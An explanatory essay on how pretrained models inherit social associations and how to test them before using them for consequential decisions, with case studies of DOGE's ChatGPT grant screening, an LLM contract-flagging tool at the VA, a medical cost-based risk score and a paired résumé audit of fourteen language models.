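# Using Pretrained Models for Consequential Decisions: Inherited Associations, Testing and Limits on Use

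## What pretrained models learn and how they are put to other uses

A pretrained model is a neural network that a developer has trained on a very large collection of text or images to do a general task, such as predicting the next word. Other people then apply it to their own tasks. Employers, hospitals and government offices now use such models to help decide who gets an interview, which patient a doctor sees first and which grants to keep when a budget is cut. Repurposing means using a model for a decision that its training objective did not represent.

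In early 2025 Justin Fox, who worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), gave ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, short descriptions of more than a thousand humanities grants. He asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), then merged the answers into the lists from which DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) held the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

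ChatGPT had general training in which words go together but none in judging grants. That general training shapes its answers to any question a user asks.

### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, the first large-scale stage of training, a language model learns to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a large body of text. Given a run of tokens, called the context, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, and moves on to the next position. Some models instead predict a hidden word in the middle of a passage. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) explains that the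 target in both cases is a conditional distribution, which is the probability of each token given the context.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats the same procedure as a classification problem in which the correct label for a context is the full distribution of tokens that followed it in the data. Suppose, for example, that "The nurse picked up" is followed by "her" eight times in ten and "his" twice. A model that gives the two words equal probability has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a penalty of 0.50, the lowest possible. Training reduces the penalty, so the model learns the association regardless of why most nurses in the text are women or whether sex is relevant to what a later user wants to know.

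The model stores much of this in embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words or passages and place similar items close together. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes an older technique that illustrates the idea, the co-occurrence matrix. This table counts how often each word appears near each other word, and a word's row of counts fixes its position in space. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which for positive counts runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (same direction). If "nurse" appears near "she" and "he" 8 and 2 times, "midwife" 9 and 1 times, and "engineer" 2 and 8 times, these pronoun counts alone place "nurse" closer to "midwife" (cosine 0.99) than to "engineer" (0.47).

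Current models build no such table, but *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found that correlations between pairs of tokens still shape what networks learn across a range of architectures, including the transformers behind today's chatbots. The resulting arrangement of words also persisted through large changes to the co-occurrence counts, because many words together determine it. If associations with sex or race behave the same way, deleting the most offensive sentences from a training corpus would achieve less than one might hope, because many innocuous words would still carry the pattern.

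*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the bias of language models with the frequency of stereotypical word pairings in each model's own pretraining corpus. The correlation between the two rose early in training, while the models were also improving at LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The paper conjectures that models learn stereotypes as frequent word pairings, in the same way they learn grammar and idiom. That fits the arithmetic above, but the evidence is a correlation, and many things improve early in training for unrelated reasons.

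### Matching images to captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images paired with captions. One part of the model turns an image into an embedding, and another turns a text into an embedding of the same length, so the two can be compared directly. As Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, the training program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption in a batch, then adjusts the weights to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatched ones.

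Training rewards any cue that helps the model pick out the right caption. For example, a photograph of a man outside a courthouse might be captioned "suspect arrives for burglary trial". The courthouse is a useful cue. But if men appear under crime captions more often than under captions in general, the man is a cue too, and training will move pictures of men a little closer to words about crime. These small shifts add up over hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs, so that a search of face photographs for "terrorist" returns mostly Middle Eastern men, as Hamidieh and colleagues found.

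An inherited association is a link that a model learned in earlier training and carries into a new use. Most are harmless or useful, such as the link between courthouses and trials. The training objective cannot distinguish these from a link between a face and a crime, because both improve the model's fit to its training data.

### How much of the bias comes from the data

Researchers had long assumed that the training data caused such associations, but they could not measure this because nobody had labelled the people in the images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides these labels for a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, on which several versions of CLIP were trained. A detection program drew 277 million boxes around people, and about 200 million, in 108 million images, remained after the team discarded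 those too small to read. Automatic classifiers then labelled each person's apparent gender and apparent race or ethnicity, with "unclear" as an option for both. More than half of the boxes were labelled "unclear" for race.

About 42% of the boxes contained men and 35% contained women. White people were the largest labelled racial group, roughly four times the size of the next largest, Black people. The team then selected every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those images with the people in the whole collection. The share of men was 57% higher in the crime-captioned images, the share of people labelled Black was 51% higher, and the share labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher. With a 206% increase, a group making up 2% of the collection would make up about 6% of the crime-captioned images. The shares labelled White and East Asian were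 each 22% lower.

These figures are based on captions, and a person pictured with a crime word in the caption may be a judge, a victim or an actor in a police drama rather than a criminal. The racial labels also need some caution. In a check of 648 images, agreement between the classifier and human annotators scored 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreement between the two humans was hardly better, at 0.65. The gender classifier sometimes used clothing and other context. If the race classifier did the same, and treated a war zone as evidence that someone was Middle Eastern, the 206% figure would be somewhat too high, though that effect seems unlikely to have produced a tripling by itself.

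The larger contribution of Girrbach and colleagues is to measure how well bias in the data predicts bias in the models. For each of some 2,300 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the captions containing the word, kept those whose images showed only women or only men, and used the share showing women as the measure of data bias. For CLIP, they measured how much closer the word's embedding lay to pictures of women than to pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, they produced up to 100 usable images per category with prompts such as "a picture of a sailor" and counted the women. A linear fit on data bias explained 57 to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test photographs, and 63 to 64% in two versions of Stable Diffusion. The paper rounds these figures to 60 to 70%.

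The percentage measures how well the data predict variation between categories, that is, which words lean female in the model, which lean male, and by how much relative to one another. It does not mean that the data cause two thirds of the harm. It also does not rule out exaggeration, because a model that doubled every lean in its training data would still fit a straight line perfectly.

The remaining 30 to 40% has several possible sources. A word can become associated with a gender indirectly, through other words that appear near it, and a count of direct co-occurrences will miss this. The training algorithm and the order of the data may also matter, though testing that would require retraining CLIP from scratch. Nonlinear relationships contribute little, since allowing for them raised the explained share by only one to three percentage points. Some of the remainder is probably measurement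 error, given that changing the test photographs was enough to move the CLIP figure from 57 to 71%. These figures cover only gender. The equivalent analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared often enough with people who were not White, so the crime figures for Black and Middle Eastern people establish a skew in the data but not its transfer to the model.

Anyone choosing a model whose training data can be inspected can use simple counts from that data to predict fairly well which words the model will associate with a gender. The counts can't reliably rule out such an association for any particular word.

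### Post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore add post-training to make the model follow instructions and behave as they intend. They usually start by training it on written examples of good answers. Then they have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and adjust the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. ChatGPT and its competitors have all gone through post-training.

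Post-training starts from the pretrained weights. It changes what users see and can teach a model to decline a request for a racist joke, but it appears to have less effect on the underlying associations. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that the correlation between a model's bias and its pretraining corpus largely remained after post-training.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how expert a user was according to such a model's internal representation, and the reading level of the answer the model wrote. Each prompt contained a question followed by a line in which the user mentioned a demographic trait and, in some versions, a profession. Age and education, which are somewhat relevant to how to pitch an answer, affected every model. Traits that should be irrelevant also affected every model, and their effects showed more in the internal scores than in the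 text. The paper concludes that behavioural tests underestimate the demographic associations a model contains.

An association that never reaches a chatbot's answers may still do harm when the model is repurposed, since the new use may draw on the internal representation directly or pose a question that post-training never covered. It is more reasonable to assume the association is harmless when the model is used only as a chatbot.

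### Three ways to give a model a new task

Adapting a pretrained model to a new decision takes the least computation when the developer freezes the original network and trains only an added final layer. The developer runs each example through the network, records the embedding it produces, and fits a simple formula that multiplies each number in the embedding (a feature) by a weight and adds up the results. If the embedding has 768 numbers, there are 769 values to fit, including a constant, and a few thousand labelled examples will often suffice. Hamidieh and colleagues note that well-known systems such as LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, similarly reuse a frozen image encoder, but with a language model attached instead of the simple formula. The added layer can ignore a feature by giving it zero weight. But if the features reveal a person's sex, and sex correlates with past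 decisions in the labelled examples, the fitted formula will tend to use that information.

Fine-tuning continues training on the new task, changing all the weights or a chosen part of them. Girrbach and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP, a model of the same family as CLIP, to make the gender classifier that did the labelling in the LAION-400M study. They assembled 100,000 images, most with labels on which three other models agreed, and trained on 80% of them. The classifier was right on 97.2% of held-out images from the same source, and on 95% and 90% of images in two outside collections. Accuracy typically declines in this way, so an accuracy figure means little without the population it came from. Inherited associations also often persist through fine-tuning.

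Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The user describes the decision in words and takes the answer from the model's continuation. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* cites theoretical work from 2021 showing that next-word prediction helps with classifying texts when the classification can be recast as completing a sentence. For example, classifying a review as positive or negative can be recast as completing "This review is" with "good" or "bad", and this loses little.

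The question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" left out a great deal. Fox put it to ChatGPT about grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, and asked for an answer of under 120 characters beginning with yes or no. According to McMahon, Fox gave the model no definition of DEI and did not know how it interpreted the term. The model had only the brief descriptions in a spreadsheet. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to digitise antique books with movable flaps, which it described as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting head, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. When he was shown some of its reasons under oath, he disagreed with them.

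It is impossible to tell how far inherited associations produced those answers. The words "at all" set a very low bar, which may explain most of the yeses. McMahon raised another possibility, that the model inferred what its user was looking for and supplied it. In choosing the grants, DOGE also relied on keyword searches, on ratings by the agency's own staff and on whether the award dated from the Biden administration. The ruling rests on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority, and the government appealed in July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

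The episode does show how prompting differs from adding a last layer or fine-tuning. Those methods require users to collect examples of correct decisions, some of which they can set aside as a test. A user can write a prompt without any such examples, and so can think of a use for a model, make a thousand decisions with it the same afternoon and never find out how many were wrong.

### Measuring differences between groups

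Finding out requires some agreed measures. The table defines the basic ones, with invented figures.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential decision | A decision that materially affects a person's job, care, money, rights or access to services | A model ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads the top 20, so the ranking ends 380 applications |
| Intrinsic bias | Bias in the model itself, apart from any particular use | The embedding of "nurse" has a cosine of 0.30 with pictures of women and 0.22 with pictures of men |
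| Extrinsic bias | Bias in the outputs or decisions of a particular use | Among equally qualified applicants for a nursing post, women score 6.8 out of 10 on average and men 6.1 |
| Paired test | A comparison of outputs for two inputs identical except for one attribute | 500 CVs go in under a man's name and again under a woman's; 40 results change, 30 of them in the man's favour |
| Selection-rate gap | The difference between two groups in the share selected | 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women get interviews, a gap of 15 percentage points |
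| False-negative gap | The difference between two groups in the share of deserving or urgent cases the model misses | Of 50 urgent patients in each group, the model misses 5 in one and 10 in the other: 10% against 20% |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the interview example, it is 30 divided by 45, or 0.67.

The measures can give conflicting results for the same system. A paired test isolates the effect of the attribute it varies, so its result is easy to interpret. It needs a control because many chatbots give varying answers to identical inputs, and some of those 40 results might have changed anyway. It can also miss the effects of other differences between men's and women's CVs, such as career breaks or football clubs. A model that marks down career breaks can pass a test that swaps only names and still produce a selection-rate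 gap among actual applicants. But the gap alone doesn't show whether the difference reflects something the job requires.

Equal selection rates can hide unequal mistakes. Suppose two groups of 100 patients each contain 40 urgent cases, and a model marks 40 patients in each group as urgent. The selection rates are equal, but if 36 of the 40 are correct in one group and 28 in the other, the model has missed 10% of the urgent cases in the first group and 30% in the second. Detecting this difference requires knowing which patients were urgent. A hospital can often establish that within days from its own records, but an employer using a model to screen applicants seldom learns how the people it turned away would have done the job.

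## Checking that the model's output measures what the decision needs

Comparing groups shows whether a model treats people alike, but not whether it measures the right quantity. An accurate, even-handed estimate of the wrong quantity leads to bad decisions. Before running any test, whoever proposes the use should write down the decision, the quantity it ought to depend on, what the model produces, and the evidence that the output tracks that quantity.

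Model outputs tend to have names that overstate what they measure. A "risk score" may be a forecast of next year's medical bill, and a "relevance" rating may reflect how many words two documents share. For a risk score, it helps to specify the outcome it predicts, the period it covers, and the records used to measure that outcome.

### Wrong targets and inherited associations

A model has the wrong target when its output measures something other than what the decision needs, even if that measurement is accurate. People often confuse this problem with an inherited association, partly because both can hurt the same groups.

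Suppose a lender wants to know whether applicants will repay, but asks a chat model how confident each application letter sounds. Even an unbiased model's answer would measure the wrong thing. Asking for the probability of repayment would fix this, but the model might still give a lower figure when a Nigerian name appears under an otherwise identical letter. That difference would come from an inherited association, which changing the question may not remove.

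### A risk score that predicted cost

The best-known example in medicine of an algorithm predicting the wrong thing did not involve a pretrained model. American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. Places are limited, so many hospitals used a commercial algorithm to decide which patients to consider. Its developer built it for this purpose and trained it on insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost over the coming year. Race was not among the inputs. Hospitals treated the algorithm's score as a measure of how much care a patient needed.

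*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the bills and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one academic hospital to compare their scores with cost, which the developer had trained the model to predict, and with illness, which mattered for the programme. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the score showed little racial bias as a forecast of cost. But at the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

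Both results can be true because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on others with the same number of chronic conditions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* attributes the lower spending to long-standing inequalities in access to care. A model that accurately forecasts spending therefore reproduces those inequalities.

The label is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. To see how much the choice of label mattered, the team trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The team then worked with the developer on a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess illness of Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

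Later accounts often quote a bigger change. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, for example, links replacing the cost proxy to a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help. Those figures come from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The rise measures the size of the disparity, and none of the new labels closed that much of it. The findings come from one algorithm at one centre, but other hospitals that use cost forecasts this way have good reason to look for the same problem.

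The usual tests would have missed this fault. A paired test that changed only a patient's race would not have changed the algorithm's inputs, and an accuracy test would have compared its predictions with the bills. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this fault label bias and has reviewers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Reviewers need records other than the bills to answer that question.

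### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies ideas that social scientists developed for tests and questionnaires to systems used for decisions. A construct is something people can't observe directly, such as need for care or the quality of a teacher, and have to infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which applies the framework to language models that grade other models' answers, explains that validity is a matter of degree and depends on the context. For example, a cost forecast may be a valid measure for setting next year's budget even if it is a poor measure of need for care.

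Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) also uses to examine a measure of bias in search rankings. The table applies them to the care-management score.

| Part | What to ask | The care-management score |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does it cover all the relevant aspects of the construct? | No, it leaves out illness that nobody treated |
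| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct? | Only partly: at equal scores, Black patients had more chronic conditions |
| Discriminant validity | What else does it capture? | Access to care |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that people can observe? | It predicted bills well but understated Black patients' illness |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know about the construct? | Poor access leaves illness untreated, yet it lowers the score |
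| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Patients who already received less care are offered fewer places |

Face validity requires no data, which may be why so many checks stop there. The framework also covers reliability, including whether a measure gives the same result when repeated. That matters for chat models, whose answers vary, but a reliable measure can still be wrong. The cost score, for example, would have given each patient the same number every time it was run on the same data, and it was still the wrong measure.

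### The humanities grants

A reviewer can look up the label a purpose-built model was trained to predict, but a general chat model has no label for the new decision, so the prompt has to define the target. Justin Fox asked ChatGPT about DEI without defining it, although his style instructions were more exact. Fortune (2026) reports that one version of the prompt told the model to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

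The decision was whether to cancel a grant that the National Endowment for the Humanities had already awarded. As McMahon reads the endowment's statute, what happens to a grant after it is awarded depends on whether the recipient has complied with its purposes and terms. ChatGPT's answer about whether a grant was linked to DEI does not measure compliance. Congress had even told the endowment to support work on minority and tribal cultures, so a "yes" would sometimes have indicated that a grant was doing what the law intended.

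Even if one accepts the administration's aim of ending funding for DEI, the prompt was a poor measure, and Fox could have discovered this. The endowment's staff had already rated grants as low, medium, high or "N/A" for their connection with DEI and related subjects. Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". The staff's ratings and ChatGPT's answers measured roughly the same thing, and when they disagreed, he treated the disagreement as a reason to cancel more grants instead of finding out which was right.

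Reading a few dozen answers would have helped. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum whose description mentioned an "inclusive" experience, for repairs on a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for the preservation of old Boston Pops broadcasts. None of these has much to do with a disadvantaged group, which suggests that the model was answering yes on the basis of weak connections.

Other answers look more like inherited associations. McMahon found hundreds of cases in which ChatGPT's reason made clear that it had said yes solely because a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. One comparison in the ruling is close to a paired test. ChatGPT marked a discussion series on Chinese American veterans' experience of war as DEI, but not a programme in which veterans and people in West Texas would discuss war literature. The comparison is only suggestive because the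 two projects differed in other ways. "Chinese American" is also a reasonable clue to DEI on some definitions.

Fox, who used ChatGPT, also associated a focus on race with DEI. He testified that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, counted as DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." A model that matched Fox's understanding of DEI perfectly would therefore have given many of the same answers as ChatGPT.

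More accurate labels would have saved few grants, though they would have corrected many absurd reasons for cancelling them. DOGE's lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel, and it spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McMahon counted 1,057 that DOGE had labelled as DEI and cancelled on that basis alone. That leaves roughly 420 cancelled without the label and about 40 kept, so a grant cleared of any connection to DEI still had about a nine in ten chance of being cancelled. McDonald, the endowment's acting head, asked DOGE to let projects continue where the stated rationale itself showed no DEI component, but Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused.

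In the litigation, the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this in the ruling of 7 May 2026, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called those answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name any grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for marking it. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files invented citations and blames the chatbot.

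The constitutional claims also did not depend on whether a label was correct. If officials cancel a grant because they believe it expresses a disfavoured view, the motive is unlawful even when they have misread the grant, so an accuracy test would not have been a defence. This reasoning concerns constitutional limits on government. Hiring tools fall under discrimination law, which has its own rules.

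The order requires the government to withdraw the termination notices but does not compel immediate payment. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, says the government must comply while its appeal proceeds.

### The veterans' contracts

DOGE also used language models to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals. A February 2025 executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and the VA has 76,000 contracts by its own count. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote the first version of a tool on his second day on the job. It marked contracts as "munchable", meaning the VA could do without them. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and a list of the more than 2,000 contracts the tool had flagged, and showed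 them to experts in AI and procurement.

The program used a model in two passes, first to extract basic facts from each contract, such as its number and total value, and then to judge whether the contract was "munchable." In both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which in a government contract contain little more than summary information. ProPublica notes that OpenAI's models could by then take inputs more than 50 times as long, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already contracted for.

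The program extracted a value of $34 million for each of about 1,100 contracts, or $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The model sometimes picked out an irrelevant number from the page and sometimes used an outdated version of the contract. Sorting the values would have exposed the error in a minute. The task didn't need a model, because the correct amounts were in a public database.

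A more basic problem was that the prompt tested for the wrong thing. The VA needed to know whether it could end a contract without harming veterans, but the prompt's main test was whether the contract directly supported patient care. Hospitals also depend on many services that do not directly support care. The model applied the criterion roughly as written and flagged contracts for internet service because they were "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. That was true, but hospitals still need internet service.

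The model flagged more than 500 contracts for the other common reason, that VA staff could do the work themselves. Judging this requires information about what staff the hospitals had and whom they could recruit, which the first pages of a contract don't contain. Lavingia also told ProPublica that the VA was under a hiring freeze at the time.

In one case the model extracted so little from the text that it filled every field with "not found". It still flagged the contract, on the assumption that the work was administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

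The prompt contained some corrections based on earlier runs, but ProPublica found that all of them addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia recalled that a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. If people examine only the contracts a model didn't flag, each revision will make it flag more. These revisions may look like improvements even though they only lower the threshold for flagging a contract.

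Lavingia responded to the criticism by saying that the list was only a starting point, that VA staff had corrected the wrong values, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA also said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. Some employees said the process was so opaque that they could not tell who had made the final decisions.

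It is therefore uncertain how much harm the tool did. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on the flagged list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Reviewers might have chosen some of those even without the tool. ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

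### What the models got wrong and what people got wrong

Some of these errors were the models' own. A competent reader would not mistake a stray number for a contract's value, or conclude from an empty form that a safety service was unnecessary. The VA model also labelled many audit and compliance contracts as munchable despite instructions meant to protect them. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, and could read each contract in full.

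A stronger model would have helped much less with the errors that most affected the lists. People chose "direct patient care" as the test of whether a hospital needed something, and a link to DEI as grounds for cancelling a history project. They left the key terms undefined and gave the models a fraction of the relevant documents. A model cannot recover a fact missing from its input, such as a hiring freeze, or work out from a badly chosen criterion what its user should have asked.

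Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented the main harm in the grants case, because officials were using the label to penalise a viewpoint. The worst mistakes in the contracts case required both a careless prompt and a model that gave confident answers where it should have returned "cannot tell". Inherited associations may have affected which grants ChatGPT marked, but they explain little of the harm in either case and none of the harm from the care-management score. Testing all three systems only for bias inherited from pretraining would therefore have missed most of their problems.

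### A worked check

Consider a city housing department that receives 4,000 repair requests a month and can inspect 400 homes within two days. It wants a chat model to read tenants' messages and choose the 400. All the figures here are invented.

**The decision** is which homes an inspector visits within two days.

The decision should depend on whether the home contains a hazard likely to injure someone soon, such as a gas leak or exposed wiring.

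The model answers the question "How urgent is this message?" with a number from 1 to 10. This number may not be a good measure of danger, because a message can sound urgent without describing any danger.

The evidence has to come from inspections. The department's old files aren't enough, because they cover only homes that somebody thought worth visiting. The department therefore picks 400 recent requests at random and inspects the home in each, without showing the inspectors the ratings. They find 40 dangerous homes.

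The department can handle a tenth of requests, so it looks at the 40 highest-rated messages in the sample. These identify 18 of the 40 dangerous homes. Random selection would have found about four, so the ratings are informative. But the model missed 22, or 55%, and the staff who currently sort requests by hand would have found 24. On this evidence, the department should keep sorting requests by hand.

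The model's ratings measured how distressed tenants sounded. It missed several dangerous homes whose tenants had calmly mentioned an occasional smell of gas, and gave many of its highest ratings to furious messages about dripping taps. The department rewrites the prompt to list the hazards it cares about, tells the model to ignore tone, and allows "not enough information" as an answer. When the model gives that answer, someone telephones the tenant. The department tests the new prompt on a fresh random sample of 400, because it used the old sample to write the prompt and results on that sample would look too good. This time, the homes the model selects and those identified after a call include 30 of the 40 dangerous ones, within the same limit on inspections.

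Once it has a better target, the department can look for an inherited association. In 25 of the 40 dangerous homes, the tenants wrote in fluent English, and the system misses four of those homes, or 16%. It misses six of the other 15, or 40%. With so few homes, the gap could be due to chance, so the department needs more inspections before relying on this comparison.

If the gap persists, it has at least two possible explanations. Tenants who struggle with English may leave out facts that the model needs, or the model may rate the same facts lower when the grammar is poor. To test this, the department can take 200 messages, correct the English without adding or removing any facts, and have the model rate both versions several times. If the corrected messages score higher, the quality of the English is affecting the ratings. If the scores are the same, the likelier problem is missing information,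 and a form in the tenant's own language would help more than a different model.

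## Testing models that screen job applicants

A paired résumé audit compares hiring decisions on two applications that usually differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex. The auditor doesn't need to know how well rejected applicants would have done the job, because both applications should get the same decision.

Economists developed the method to test human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and reported in 2004 that distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and again found that White names did better. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) followed the design of that second experiment but tested 14 language models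 instead of employers.

### The steps of the audit

The team drew about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs from a mix of companies matching the one in Kline's experiment. Using many real jobs matters because a model may react to the same name differently for a sales associate job than for a financial analyst job.

Four pairs of matched candidate profiles were built for each job posting, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same schools, grades, previous employers, job titles, age and gender.

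In each pair, one candidate got a distinctively White name and the other got a distinctively Black name, both from the earlier field experiments' lists. Names also suggest social class, so the audit measures the response to everything a name suggests, not to race alone.

Every model got the same prompt wording, with instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Each prompt presented one candidate, along with the company, job title, location and date of the posting, but no description of the duties.

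The team set each model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable word instead of sampling among likely ones. They then recorded a yes or no for each of the 48,048 candidates.

### McNemar's test

If a model accepts both candidates in a pair, or rejects both, the name did not change the decision. Only pairs with different decisions contribute to the gap between the groups' acceptance rates.

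GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave different decisions in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. Only the candidate with the White name got an interview in 953 of them, and only the candidate with the Black name did in 443. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. This is close to the gap among human employers in Kline's experiment, which later papers put at between 1.6 and 2.1 points.

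McNemar's test compares such a split with a series of coin tosses. If the model had no preference between the two sets of names, each of the 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. With *b* pairs favouring one group and *c* favouring the other, the test statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

For GPT-3.5-turbo this is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 one time in twenty and above 10.8 one time in a thousand, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

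The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each posting is used in four pairs. A model that reacts to names for one job may do so in all four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, and none of their conclusions changed.

A much smaller audit could easily have missed this gap. With 500 pairs and the same proportions, about 20 pairs would favour the White name and 9 the Black name, giving a statistic of 3.4, just short of the usual threshold. A vendor that reports "no significant difference" after testing a few hundred pairs has therefore ruled out only large gaps.

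### Results for fourteen models

The table lists Gao and colleagues' results in order of the race gap. A positive gap favours White or male names, and "null" means the range of plausible values includes zero. The percentages in the fourth column are shares of the 24,024 pairs.

| Model | Callback rate | Race gap (points) | Pairs with different decisions | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
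| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 1,396 (5.8%) | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (null) | 1,775 (7.4%) | +0.11 (null) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (null) | 895 (3.7%) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (null) | 2,803 (11.7%) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (null) | 2,282 (9.5%) | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 1,942 (8.1%) | −0.03 (null) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 1,667 (6.9%) | not tested |
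| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 908 (3.8%) | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 547 (2.3%) | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 975 (4.1%) | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 2,219 (9.2%) | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 1,335 (5.6%) | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 1,406 (5.9%) | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 3,643 (15.2%) | −0.84 |

Of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo, nine favoured Black names, four had no clear race gap and none favoured White names. In 14 tests, one result may look significant by chance. Under a stricter threshold that allows for this, the small gaps for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant, but seven models still favour Black names. Ten of the 12 later models that the team tested for gender favoured women.

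The paper attributes the reversal to changes in post-training. But its evidence that older models favoured White names comes from a single model. An earlier study of a few models from the same period found no detectable bias by race or gender, although its résumés differed in more than the name.

A gap in favour of Black applicants is still a fault, because an employer using Llama-3.1-8B in this way would treat identical applications differently based on the name. The gap is also larger than the one found with GPT-3.5-turbo.

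### Changed decisions behind a small gap

GPT-oss-120b has a race gap of only −0.16 points, yet changing the name changed its decision in 2,803 pairs. The gap is small because 1,382 of those changes favoured the White name and 1,421 favoured the Black name, so they nearly cancel out. The model selected only 13% of candidates for interview. For more than four in ten of the White-named candidates it selected, it rejected an otherwise identical Black-named candidate.

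Gemma-4-31B's average gap is four times as large as GPT-oss-120b's, but it changed its decision in only 547 pairs. An employer comparing the two models by average gap would choose GPT-oss-120b, even though its decisions depend far more on the applicant's name.

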